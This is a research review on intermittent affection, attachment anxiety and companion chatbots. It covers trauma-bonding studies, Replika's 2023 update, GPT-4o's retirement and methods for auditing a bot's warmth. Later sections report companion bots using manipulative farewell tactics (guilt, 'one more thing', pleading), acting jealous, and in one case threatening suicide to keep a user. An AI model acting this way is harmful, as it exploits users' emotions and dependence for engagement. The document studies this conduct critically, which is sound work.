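The best-known theory of intermittent affection between adults came from research on abused women. In 1981, the psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed that women form strong "traumatic bonds" with violent men when two conditions combine. The first is unequal power, which lowers the dominated woman's opinion of herself and makes her feel less and less able to manage without her partner. The second is intermittent abuse, in which violent episodes give way to apologies, promises and declarations of love. The man's kindness is then more rewarding than ordinary kindness because it relieves a fear he created. Dutton and Painter compared the bond to an elastic band that stretches as the woman moves away and then snaps her back.

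Some of the support for the theory comes from animals. Henderson cites a 1955 experiment by Fischer in which dogs that were sometimes indulged and sometimes punished became more oriented towards people than dogs that were always indulged.

Dutton and Painter (1993) tested the theory in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*. They interviewed 75 women who had recently left abusive partners, 50 of whom had experienced physical violence, and assessed them again six months later. According to Henderson, who worked with the same project's data, each woman recalled the first, worst and last incidents of abuse and rated her partner's behaviour before, during and after each one, from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). Her intermittency score was the difference between her "during" and "after" ratings, averaged over the three incidents. If she rated him −5 during every incident and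 +4 afterwards, her score would be 9.

That score measures how far the man's behaviour swung, but not how often it swung or whether the woman could see it coming. In a companion paper, *The Battered Woman Syndrome* (1993), Dutton and Painter report that the predictability of the abuse was unrelated to their intermittency measure. Their work therefore can't support the claim that unpredictable affection makes people more attached. The score also combines changes in cruelty with changes in kindness. A man who goes from −5 to 0 gets the same score as one who goes from −1 to +4, though only the second is affectionate afterwards.

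The outcome measured was also quite different from attachment anxiety. The 20-item scale that Henderson describes includes "I frequently find myself wondering what he is doing" and "Without him I have nothing to live for". Dutton and Painter adapted it partly from a measure of grief after separation and partly from a measure of idealized obsession. A high score means a woman still longs for her former partner, which is closer to emotional dependence than to a fear that he will reject her.

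Six months after the first interviews, total abuse, intermittency and differences in power together explained 55 percent of the variance in the women's attachment to their former partners. That is a very large share for psychology, but because it combines all three variables, it gives little indication of how much intermittency contributed. Dutton and Painter did find that intermittency and changes in the balance of power were among the strongest predictors. Attachment faded slowly, falling by about 27 percent over the six months.

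The design leaves several other explanations open. The women rated the incidents after they had left, and someone who misses a man may remember his apologies as warmer than they were. Dutton and Painter's own theory holds that a woman's memory shifts towards the good times as the shock wears off. Fear is another possible explanation, because danger activates the attachment system whatever the partner does afterwards. Money may also have played a part, since in Henderson's analysis women who had considered going back for financial reasons scored somewhat higher on the longing scale (a correlation of .21). Every woman in the study had suffered abuse, so they could not be compared with women whose partners had been inconsistent but not frightening. An encyclopedia entry, *Traumatic Bonding*, concludes that researchers have not studied lasting affection for an abuser rigorously enough to reach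 definitive findings.

Henderson addressed anxious attachment more closely by using interviews to rate the attachment patterns of 63 of the women. Because childhood research links inconsistent care to anxious attachment, Henderson predicted that women with a preoccupied pattern, which combines high anxiety with low avoidance, would have had more intermittent partners. A direct test did not support this prediction. The result is only weak evidence against a link, since 87 percent of the women had one of the two patterns marked by high anxiety, which left little variation to explain.

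Henderson also found that many of the women still thought about their former partners a great deal, but only 6 percent had gone back within six months, compared with 22 to 78 percent in earlier studies over similar periods. Women with preoccupied attachment had left and returned more often during the relationship, allowing for its length (a correlation of .32). Attachment anxiety may therefore affect whether someone keeps returning to a partner who treats them unevenly, even if that treatment didn't cause the anxiety.

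More recent interviews describe something closer to true unpredictability. According to the University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build ‘trauma bonds’ with victims*, all the women researcher Mags Lesiak interviewed described men who were charming and often fiercely devoted at first, then alternated at random between cruelty and warmth. Lesiak sees this as the abuser's strategy. These interviews can establish what the women went through, but not how they would have felt about men who were just as cruel in a predictable way.

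### Keenness at the start of a romance

In experiments on dating, people face doubt about another person's interest without the violence. In *He Loves Me, He Loves Me Not*, Whitchurch, Wilson and Gilbert (2010) told 47 female students at the University of Virginia that men at other universities had looked at their Facebook profiles and rated how well they would get along with each woman. Each woman then saw the profiles of four attractive, fictitious men. The researchers told one group that these were the men who had liked them most, another that the men had given them average ratings, and a third that either could be true.

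The women preferred men who liked them a lot to men who liked them an average amount, as earlier research would predict, but the uncertain women were the most attracted. On an index of standardized ratings, attraction averaged 0.57 in the uncertain group, 0.12 among women who knew the men liked them best and −0.62 among those who knew they were liked an average amount. The uncertain women also said that the men had popped into their heads more often, averaging 5.07 on a nine-point scale compared with 3.56 for women who were sure of being liked best. Whitchurch and her colleagues suspected that people take such thoughts as a sign of attraction, though their data gave only tentative support for this idea.

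The result needs repeating, because each group had about 16 women and the difference between the two highest groups was barely statistically significant (p = .04). It is also not evidence that uncertainty made the women anxious, because the uncertain women were in at least as good a mood as those who knew the men liked them best.

Gurit Birnbaum and colleagues found the opposite effect on attraction. The University of Rochester's *Uncertainty in a date dampens interest in a mate* describes their first study, in which 51 women and 50 men chatted online with a member of the research team whom they took for another participant. All the women saw the same photograph of a man, and all the men saw the same photograph of a woman. After the chat, participants could send one last message. The researchers told some of them that a message from the other person was already waiting, and the rest that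 there was none. Those with a message waiting rated the person's sexual desirability at 3.15 out of 5, compared with 2.73 among the others.

The two experiments created different kinds of doubt. In Virginia, the worst a woman could expect to learn was that a stranger found her average. In Israel, receiving no message suggested a lack of interest, so those participants faced possible rejection as well as uncertainty. In *Are you into me?*, Birnbaum, Kanat-Maymon and colleagues (2018) found across all four of their experiments that uncertainty reduced the other person's appeal only when that person seemed uninterested. By analogy, a user who wonders whether a bot adores her or merely likes her may become keener on it, while one who suspects that it has lost interest may become less keen.

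The effect of uncertainty also depends on what researchers mean by attraction. In the first study of *Further Exploring the Relation Between Uncertainty and Attraction*, by Montoya, Faiella and colleagues, people felt more liking for those whose interest was certain. In the second, uncertainty produced more attraction than a control condition did, and a desire to reduce the uncertainty accounted for the increase. Someone can badly want to know what another person thinks without liking that person more. In the shock experiment *Desperately Seeking Support*, participants likewise paid more attention to unreliable helpers but thought less of them.

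People can also be keen and anxious at the same time. Whitchurch and colleagues mention a 2008 study in which Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel found that increasing people's attachment anxiety towards someone increased their attraction to that person. A new user who is both excited and nervous about a bot may therefore be responding normally to a new relationship, and comparing her with established users would exaggerate the harm.

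The effects of uncertainty may change as a relationship goes on. In their last two studies, Birnbaum and colleagues used a survey and daily reports to study established couples. People who felt valued by their partner were less uncertain about the relationship, and those who were less uncertain found their partner more desirable. Birnbaum suggests that doubt is especially threatening in a long relationship because people least expect it there. A companion bot that turns cold after a year of steady affection would resemble that situation more closely than the Facebook experiment does.

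### What changes attachment anxiety towards a partner

Attachment anxiety towards a particular partner varies a good deal over time. Girme, Agnew and colleagues (2017), in *The Ebbs and Flows of Attachment*, followed 324 people for up to a year, asking them about the same sexual partner every four months. The standard deviation of each person's attachment anxiety scores across the surveys was, on average, 0.71 on a seven-point scale. Some people's scores did not change at all, while one person's had a standard deviation of 4.24. The group's average score changed little, from 2.46 at the start to 2.29 after twelve months.

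*Fostering Attachment Security*, a Dutch study, comes closest to showing what raises or lowers anxiety. Righetti, Balliet and colleagues (2020) recruited 278 people in couples and messaged each of them seven times a day for a week to ask about the latest situation they had been in with their partner. Participants rated, among other things, how much they agreed that "We both know what the other wants", which the researchers called information certainty. About ten days after the week ended, 203 participants repeated the measure of partner-specific attachment they had completed at the start.

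People who had experienced more certainty during the week were less anxious about their partner afterwards, even allowing for how anxious they had been at the start. Each additional point of average certainty, on a five-point scale, predicted a drop of 0.50 in anxiety on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.81). People's weekly averages probably differ by less than a whole point in most cases, so the typical effect would be smaller. Compatible preferences also predicted lower anxiety, by 0.41 points. The two results may overlap, because the researchers examined these features one at a time and couples who want the same things presumably find it easier to know what each other wants.

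Half a point is also less than the 0.71 points by which people in Girme's study typically varied. A researcher who measured a bot user's anxiety only once before and once after the bot changed could easily mistake ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the change.

Righetti and colleagues measured people's average certainty and did not examine whether certainty that came and went was worse than a steady, moderate amount. They also did not measure affection, and someone can know exactly what her partner wants without knowing whether he loves her. The analysis adjusted for initial anxiety, but the ratings came from the participants, and a person who was starting to lose confidence in the relationship for some other reason might have reported less certainty first and more anxiety later.

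Studies of support point in the same direction. Girme and colleagues review work by Jeffry Simpson and others showing that people became more anxious and more avoidant in general when their partners failed to support them in stressful periods. Ximena Arriaga and colleagues found that anxious people grew less insecure when they felt validated by their partners. The first result suggests that a partner's behaviour can affect attachment beyond that relationship, at least when the partner is central to someone's life and fails them at a bad time. But the first result concerns too little support and the second concerns plenty of it, so neither shows what a mixture does.

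Girme's team measured fluctuation in people's own attachment scores, but not how consistently their partners behaved. People whose anxiety fluctuated more became less satisfied with their relationship over the year, but only if they had started with low anxiety. By the end, they were no more satisfied than people who had been anxious from the beginning. The pattern was broadly the same in a further study of 171 couples, where distress also increased.

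This complicates the idea that inconsistent bots mainly hurt people who are already anxious. Girme and colleagues confirmed in a separate sample of 409 that secure people expect stability, so they may be more shaken when they don't get it. Anxious people were less satisfied to begin with, so they also had less satisfaction to lose. Satisfaction is a different outcome from anxiety, but a trial that recruited only anxious users could miss a harm to secure ones.

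Đurić, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Loves Me, Loves Me Not*, studied people who thought their partner had mixed feelings about them. In three studies totaling 1,135 participants in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, these people reported lower personal well-being and worse relationships, apparently because the relationship felt less predictable and they felt less understood. Unpredictability is therefore a plausible link between a partner's ambivalence and a person's unhappiness, but the evidence is correlational and the outcome was well-being, not anxious attachment.

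People whose view of their partner's commitment fluctuates more are also more likely to break up later, according to several studies cited by Girme and colleagues. *Fluctuation in on‐again/off‐again romantic relationships* reports that, over eight weekly surveys, larger fluctuations in perceived commitment were associated with less stable relationships among couples who had not previously split up and reunited. If bot users behave similarly, the most common response to an inconsistent bot may be to stop using it, and a company that wants to keep its customers would have a reason to make its bot more consistent.

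All these studies rely on people's own perceptions, which anxiety can distort. In a two-week diary study by Lorne Campbell, Harris Rubin and colleagues, people in long-term dating relationships who trusted their partners less reported more variable relationship quality from day to day. Low trust could have made them see ordinary days as signs that the relationship was going well or badly. *Mind the Gap*, a study of how responsive people find their partners, acknowledges the same problem and recommends a long trial that randomly assigns couples to a treatment that improves the relationship. It would be unethical to assign people to months of inconsistent affection from a partner.

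There is little evidence on how long such changes last. Righetti's follow-up came after ten days, and nobody knows whether the difference lasted a month. General attachment style is more stable. Girme and colleagues cite studies in which 65 to 80 percent of adults fell into the same category when retested between a week and four years later. Simply Psychology's *Do Life Events Lead to Enduring Changes in Adult Attachment Styles?* summarizes a long-term study in which the chance of a shift of more than a third of a standard deviation ranged from 5 to 86 percent, depending on the event. People in that study also tended to become less anxious over time whatever happened to them, possibly because they were taking part. In a study of bots without a comparison group, a similar drift could hide a small increase in anxiety caused by the bot.

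### Which effects depend on power

*Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* lists a marked power imbalance and intermittent abuse as the two conditions that Dutton and Painter considered necessary for traumatic bonding. A companion bot cannot beat its user, take her wages or follow her if she leaves, so the 55 percent figure does not show how strongly an inconsistent bot would bind her. A bot that insulted or threatened its user between periods of affection would match these conditions more closely, though she could still close the app.

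The other effects appear under much weaker conditions. The extinction effect requires no partner, only a reward that someone wants and cannot predict. The men in the Facebook experiment had no power over the women, who had never met them. In Righetti's study, certainty predicted a change in attachment anxiety, but power did not. However, power was measured by asking who had more influence over everyday situations, such as what to do that evening, so we can learn little from the answers about couples in which one partner controls the other.

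Power can also come from unequal dependence, without threats. A user may rely on a bot for comfort while the bot needs nothing from her, and its maker can alter it overnight without asking her. *Desperately Seeking Support* had a mild version of this, because only the helper could stop the shock. Righetti and colleagues found that highly anxious people were slightly less satisfied with their relationship in situations where they and their partner depended on each other more than usual. The researchers suspected that the person's own dependence was the reason. A user who turns to a bot every night because she can't sleep may face the same uncertainty as one who chats to it for amusement, but she depends far more on the reply.

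## How and why companion bots change in warmth

A companion bot can turn cold because its maker has replaced the software behind it, because a filter has blocked its reply, or by chance. The user may see the same flat message each time, but only some of these changes recur. If the bot goes cold once and stays cold, the user has a loss to get over rather than the continuing uncertainty of inconsistent care. Most of the evidence from real users concerns such one-time changes, so it is more relevant to grief than to anxious attachment.

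### Eight sources of change

Most companion bots now run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The model stores nothing between replies, so each time the user writes, the app sends it a block of text that typically contains a description of the bot's character, some notes from earlier conversations and the most recent messages. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is, picks one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The bot's warmth can change at any of these steps, or through rules the company adds around them.

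Updating or replacing the model changes the program that makes the predictions. The new model may behave differently even with the same character description.

A safety filter checks what the user or the bot has written and, if it finds something forbidden, replaces the reply with a stock refusal. Companies can also train the model to refuse. Either way, a bot that has been affectionate for an hour can suddenly become impersonal.

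Memory fails because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation outgrows that limit, the app drops the oldest messages or shortens them to a summary. It may also search its notes on earlier conversations for relevant details, but the search can miss them. If a user has told her bot about a quarrel with her sister, it might ask about the sister one day and show no knowledge of her the next.

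Persona drift is a bot's gradual loss of its assigned character during a long chat. As the chat grows, the description of the character, such as a tender partner, makes up less and less of the model's input, and the model tends to continue in the style of the latest messages. After an hour of discussing a tax return, the bot may sound businesslike instead of tender. Starting a new chat can restore the character.

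Random sampling can make a bot's warmth vary even when nobody has changed the bot. To keep replies from becoming repetitive, apps usually have the model pick at random among the likelier words. If this makes a bot open one conversation in ten flatly, a user who starts 20 conversations a week has an 88 percent chance of at least one flat opening in a given week (1 − 0.9²⁰). Each reply also depends on the earlier ones, so a flat opening can make the rest of the conversation flat too.

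The last three sources are rules in the app. A paywall stops the conversation when a free allowance runs out, or reserves romantic replies for subscribers. A scripted mood makes the bot cheerful or sulky on a timetable or at random, while an affection score rises when the user compliments the bot or visits daily and falls when she stays away. The app then prompts the model to write warmly or coolly depending on the score. Finally, a reply can arrive late because the servers are busy, or because a designer wanted the bot to seem like a person with other things to do.

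| Source | Single break or recurring | Can the user foresee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model update or replacement | A single break, unless the company keeps making changes | Only if the company announces it |
| Safety filter | Recurs when certain topics come up | Often, once she has learned the topics |
| Lost memory | Recurs irregularly | Hardly |
| Persona drift | Recurs in long chats | Partly, because it grows with length |
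| Random sampling | Recurs all the time | No |
| Paywall | Recurs, often daily | Yes, if the limit is fixed |
| Scripted mood or affection score | Recurs | Yes for a timetable or a score she understands, no for a random mood |
| Delayed reply | Recurs | Only if the delays follow a pattern |

These entries are inferred from how the software works, so measurements of a particular app could differ. Lost memory and random sampling come closest to the unpredictable care described in attachment theory, because the user can't foresee them or do much about them. An affection score instead makes the bot's warmth depend on how much attention the user gives it, whereas a good caregiver's warmth depends on what the person being cared for needs.

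### Replika's 2023 update

The best-documented sudden change in warmth happened at Replika, a companion app. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay, a subscription feature, for all users without warning. Bots that had returned their users' advances now answered "let's change the subject". Users did not know why the bots had changed or how long the change would last. On March 24, the company restored the feature for people who had signed up before February.

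In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues used software to classify the tone and emotion of 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. The daily number of negative posts rose from 23 before the update to 141 after it. Total posts also rose, from 93 a day to 374, so the negative share rose less sharply, from about 25 to 38 percent. The negative share did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or around a different Replika update in June 2023, so a seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain the increase.

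The number of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, though this was still less than 1 percent of the total. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. In 60 of them, users linked their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in the other 40, to losing it.

The figures for fear are the most relevant to anxiety. After the update, fearful posts tripled from 10 to 31 a day, but their share of all posts fell from about 11 to 8 percent because total posts rose even more. Sadness was the most common emotion after the update, though its lead over fear could be due to chance. The software also cannot distinguish fear of rejection from fear of having wasted money on a subscription.

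De Freitas and colleagues note that the company might have adjusted its filters several times after the first update, so the episode may have included repeated changes, though the first update seemed to have the largest effect. Their data end before the company restored the feature, so they cannot show whether users who got their old bots back trusted them again or kept expecting another rejection, which is the most important question for studying attachment anxiety.

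The same team ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. One group read that their bot behaved as before, and a second that it had become cold and rejected their attempts to spend time with it. On a 100-point scale of expected mourning, the first group averaged 8 and the second 51. A third group read that the bot was unchanged but that they could go back to the original version. They averaged 16, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden change. Because users were assigned to groups at random, this is good evidence that coldness causes grief, at least when people imagine it. It also suggests that even a hint of change can unsettle people. None of the groups imagined a bot that was warm on some days and cold on others.

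### GPT-4o and its successors

ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, but many people treat it as a companion, and OpenAI has changed its personality several times. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o, then the default model, excessively flattering. According to *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), OpenAI reversed the update within days and acknowledged that changes to the model's default personality could be unsettling or distressing. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and cut off most users' access to the old model. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote that the old model "felt warmer—like a friend of my heart" and described crying all morning.

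Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to protesters on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying users. It later scheduled a final shutdown for February 13, 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes a blog post in which OpenAI said it had built GPT-4o's "warmth" into newer models in response to feedback. Users with AI companions told Semafor that the newer models communicated differently. Some people tried to make their own copies of GPT-4o by training another model on its output.

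Someone who relied on GPT-4o throughout would have experienced five changes in about ten months: the flattering update, its reversal, the switch to GPT-5, the return of the old model and its retirement. Each was a single break, but together they begin to resemble care that comes and goes, though only every few months. OpenAI restored the model in August after users protested, as Replika had restored its feature in March 2023, but later retired it despite further protests. Users could have learned that pleading sometimes works, which would encourage them to keep pleading.

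In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analyzed 1,482 posts from the campaign to save the model. According to The Decoder, users grieved for the model much as people grieve for a dead friend. A campaign attracts the people most upset by a loss, so its posts cannot show how common such grief was among users.

It is also uncertain how much colder the newer models were. Campaigners called them "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which assessed several generations of GPT models by clinical criteria, concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. Users may have been reacting to a different tone, or to the loss of a familiar one. A model that shows as much empathy as before but uses fewer endearments would also seem less warm to many users.

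*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), published in the Harvard Gazette in September 2026, describes a larger study by De Freitas's team that compared the Replika update with the switch to GPT-5. The researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forum. Among posts expressing attachment-related loss, about 20 percent on the Replika forum and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health.

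The Replika half of this study covers the same event as the team's earlier paper, so it is not independent confirmation. The starting figure of 13 percent is also about half of what the earlier paper's counts imply for almost the same weeks, presumably because the researchers selected or classified posts differently. Given this discrepancy, the exact size of the jump deserves little weight.

OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's users had no warning, and the reaction was milder on the ChatGPT forum. That fits the idea that people cope better with changes they can explain. But Replika's users were also more likely to be in a romantic relationship with their bot, which alone could explain the difference. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also reports that, in both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner more often expressed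 poor mental health and longing for the old version.

### Changes that keep happening

Interviews give a better picture of recurring change. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *The fragility of AI companionship*, interviewed 25 people who had close relationships with chatbots, most of them with ChatGPT. Many had seen a customized companion become generic and robotic after an update or malfunction and lose its memory of what they had shared. The change was sometimes temporary and sometimes permanent. One man had told his Character.AI friend that it had an injured leg and could not walk, and it later forgot the injury.

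Filters were another source of instability. Some bots that had once joined in sexual roleplay later refused with a stock disclaimer, while others made unsolicited sexual advances. One participant said that the system blocked their companion's messages "every now and then", as if a real girlfriend had vanished without warning. The same person felt unable to open up to ChatGPT without worrying. This account comes closest of any in the study to describing the effect of unpredictable care.

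Other participants adapted. One worked out what triggered the filter and avoided those topics. Another looked up online why a chat had stopped and learned to continue it by writing shorter messages. After a technical failure, a third downgraded ChatGPT from romantic partner to friend. Some people reminded themselves they were talking to a machine, and others stopped using the bot. So a recurring change can become predictable once a user understands the rule behind it, and people who cannot predict it may lower their expectations instead of becoming anxious. Zhang and Xie did not measure attachment anxiety, and they recruited people partly through posts about AI relationships, so the interviews cannot show which response is more common.

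Users also report changes when the model has officially stayed the same. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that about 22 percent of the discussions about models concerned personality drift within a single version. It describes the result as "chronic uncertainty" about whether a companion will stay the same. Persona drift in long chats could explain these reports, but so could random sampling, failed memory searches or small changes the company did not announce. Some users may also have become watchful enough to notice differences that had always been there. Only a record of the bot's replies could distinguish between these explanations.

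Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. Of the 1,185 posts they break down by theme, 39 percent concerned difficulties with self-regulation, including dependency, relapse, attempts to cope and harm to mental health. People go to an addiction forum to discuss such problems, so the figure does not measure how common they are among users.

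The study's individual stories are more informative. One person had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot and thought that its consistency had strengthened the attachment. Others felt "pushed away" when an update changed a bot they had grown used to. In these accounts, steady warmth built the bond and a later change hurt, whereas theories of anxious attachment describe inconsistency while the bond is forming.

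### Affection with conditions

The changes in warmth caused by updates and memory failures are mostly side effects, but a company can also profit from making affection uncertain. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had dated a companion bot as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. They concluded that the bots encouraged co-dependency in several ways, including by making their love conditional on how much the user invested in the relationship.

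The clearest example is a 23-year-old woman whose AI boyfriend would angrily block her when they argued, so she had to work to win it back. Arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and she often hit a paywall while trying to reconcile. At other times the bot was extremely warm. It praised her, promised to stay by her side and sometimes brought up a small detail she had mentioned long before, which made her feel that it cared.

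This case has most of the conditions that should produce anxiety, according to attachment theory. The affection was intense, the bot withdrew it, and she could recover it by trying harder. The paywall then interrupted their reconciliation, which might otherwise have reassured her. But this is one woman's account, and the researchers did not measure her attachment anxiety. She was still in the relationship when they spoke to her, which could reflect anxiety, enjoyment or both.

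The chats also cannot show whether anyone at the company planned the quarrels. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about jealous lovers, so a model told to play a passionate boyfriend may start arguments without being told to. The effect on the user could be the same either way, but the company's intentions may matter to a court.

### Pressure at the moment of leaving

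Some bots pressure users to stay when they try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5 to 23.2 percent, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

The team then tested six companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the bot and said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Across five of the apps, 37 percent of the bots' replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the bot would suffer if the user left, pressed for an answer to a question, or hinted at something the user would miss. A few ignored the goodbye, and some described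 the bot physically holding the user back. The share of manipulative replies ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none.

To test the tactics, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The bot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could then leave or continue. All five manipulative messages kept people chatting longer. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent another 3.6 messages on average and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after a neutral farewell. The paper's headline claim of up to 14 times more engagement fits the number of messages, but time spent rose about sixfold.

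People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after the other tactics, but not the extra time, probably because people sent a quick retort and left. Guilt explained none of the effects. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that about three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. In a further experiment, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it does not depend on an established bond.

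These experiments measured engagement, not attachment, with a bot that participants had just met. They also concern manipulation rather than inconsistency, because a bot that begs its user to stay every time is predictable.

Most of the apps, though, used these tactics only some of the time. Replika used them in 31 percent of farewells, so a user who says goodnight to it every evening might face pleading about twice a week. But the researchers created a new Replika profile for each conversation, so their audit does not show whether one person's bot would vary like this.

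In a final experiment, people read one of the farewell messages and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Needy and coercive messages raised this rating from 46 to at least 70 out of 100, but the "one more thing" message did not raise it. The crudest tactics may therefore drive many users away, while "one more thing", the most effective tactic, causes little resentment.

### When the bot is the one that acts anxious

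Several of these messages make the bot itself sound anxiously attached. In one, the bot said it existed solely for the user and begged her not to leave. Chen and Hiniker found similar behaviour in longer relationships. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him and refused to believe her when she swore she did. When a student complained that he was tired of studying, his companion said it now wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another bot acted jealous when its user mentioned her boyfriend, and sent notifications asking why she was with him.

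A bot that acts anxious does not necessarily have an anxious user. Even if a chat log is full of pleas for reassurance, they may all come from the bot, so a researcher using software to detect insecure language would have to score each side separately.

The bot's neediness might even reduce the user's worry about being rejected, because a partner who begs her to stay seems unlikely to leave. It puts her in the position of a caregiver, and she may feel obligated to the bot. The woman whose companion kept asking for reassurance thought he might need company more than she did. But the bot's accusations could increase the user's worry if she comes to feel that one wrong word will make her lose its affection. These interviews don't show which effect is stronger.

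In the most extreme case, a 21-year-old woman was dating a Character.AI bot that another user had based on a mentally ill character from a book. It insulted her, told her what to wear, and threatened to kill itself when she tried to end the relationship. She left, and told the researchers she was scared to try an AI relationship again. Her reaction sounds more like avoidance than anxious attachment, though a reaction to one frightening experience is not an attachment style.

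### Bots that are steadier than people

Many users value companion bots because the bots seem more consistent than people. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) lists emotional stability, round-the-clock availability and a lack of judgment among the common themes in thousands of positive reviews. Scientific American describes an analysis of posts about Replika in which several users said it was better than their real-world friends because it listened and did not judge them.

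De Freitas and colleagues asked 101 Replika users how far they agreed that they could count on various people and products when things went wrong. Replika scored higher than a close friend but lower than a close family member. The participants came from Replika forums, where people who had left after being let down would be scarce. Even so, these users considered Replika dependable, and many of them may have had few alternatives.

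A bot that varies a little could still be the steadiest relationship in its user's life. Friends get busy and partners come home in bad moods, but a bot answers even at three in the morning. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study reopened her Replika several years after deciding to delete it, and it told her how much it had missed her. For someone who has known mostly unreliable people, years of dependable warmth might reduce attachment anxiety. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI can make people feel secure and so more resilient, and that the risk is what the company may do to the bot.

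But a bot can be steady without being responsive. One of the people Zhang and Xie interviewed gave up asking his bot whether he should quit his job, because it never understood what he needed. Another said that talking to a chatbot was like looking in a mirror. Both could probably have predicted their bots' replies, but these did little to meet their needs.

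## Measuring inconsistency in a bot

Users' complaints are weak evidence that a companion bot is inconsistent, so someone has to send the bot messages, score the warmth of its replies and calculate how much the scores vary. The calculations are easy, but it is harder to choose conversations that are comparable from one day to the next and to score warmth without simply favoring gushing replies.

### Choosing the conversations

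An audit needs at least four kinds of conversation between the bot and a simulated user. In everyday talk, the user mentions her lunch or her commute. In conversations about distress, she reports a quarrel or a bereavement. In conversations about boundaries, she makes requests the bot should decline, such as help with skipping meals, or sets limits herself, such as asking it to stop using pet names. In the fourth kind, she returns after a week's absence, and the bot may welcome her, act hurt or fail to recognize her.

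*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) shows how to do this on a real app. A language model played nine troubled users and chatted with paid Replika accounts through an automated web browser, since most companion apps offer no direct access for other software. Each simulated user spent 40 exchanges getting to know the bot before the test scenarios began, because a bot may treat a new account differently from an established one. Each scenario lasted up to 15 turns. A second model scored how well each of the user's messages fitted her character, and the first model rewrote low-scoring messages up to twice.

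A simulated user can follow a script or react to what the bot says. For *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained a reactive one on real conversations. Over 20 turns, she confides more when the bot earns her trust and withdraws when it lectures or rushes her. This is realistic, but one cool reply early on can change everything she says afterwards, so two conversations with the same bot soon stop being comparable. A sensible compromise is to script her first few messages and let her react after that. The scripted part shows how much the bot varies when the user's messages stay the same, and the rest shows whether it recognizes and repairs a bad moment.

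### Repeating them

Suppose an auditor opens ten accounts with the same character settings and early history, and talks to each once a day for 30 days. Every conversation opens with an ordinary greeting, then moves to everyday talk, distress or boundary-setting, chosen at random. On a few extra accounts, the auditor goes silent for a week at a time to test how the bot responds when a user returns.

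Running the ten accounts side by side helps identify the cause of a change. If one bot turns cool while the other nine stay warm, the likely reason is chance or a memory failure. If all ten turn cool on the same day, the company has probably changed the model or a filter. The auditor should note the app's version number and repeat the test after an update, because the old results may no longer apply.

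A bot may remember earlier messages, so sending one account the same message every week doesn't repeat the same test. A bot that is told every week that the user's grandmother has just died, for example, will eventually give a strange answer. Researchers should therefore send identical messages to parallel accounts on the same day, and give each long-running account new events of a similar kind.

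Spreading out the conversations also helps. *Measuring affect dynamics* (Pirla, Taquet and Quoidbach, 2022) analyzed mood reports from 7,016 phone app users. Ten reports at random times over days or weeks gave a better estimate of someone's average mood than over 30 consecutive reports from a shorter period. Bots may differ from people in this respect, but thirty chats in one afternoon would miss any change caused by a later update.

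### Scoring warmth and responsiveness separately

Each reply needs separate scores for warmth and responsiveness, because a reply can sound warm without being responsive. In an example from *CompanionBench*, a woman says that she is getting married next year and is terrified. She hasn't yet mentioned her deeper fear, which is of losing control of her own life. One reply calls her "sweetheart", says that the feeling is normal and promises that the couple will be happy. Another says that marriage must look to her like giving up her own say. The second reply gets her to talk, even though the first sounds warmer.

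This failure was the most common one Liu and colleagues found in the 28 models they tested. They treated warmth as a matter of style and left it out of the ten abilities they scored. An audit of inconsistent warmth has to measure warmth, but it can score it separately from ability.

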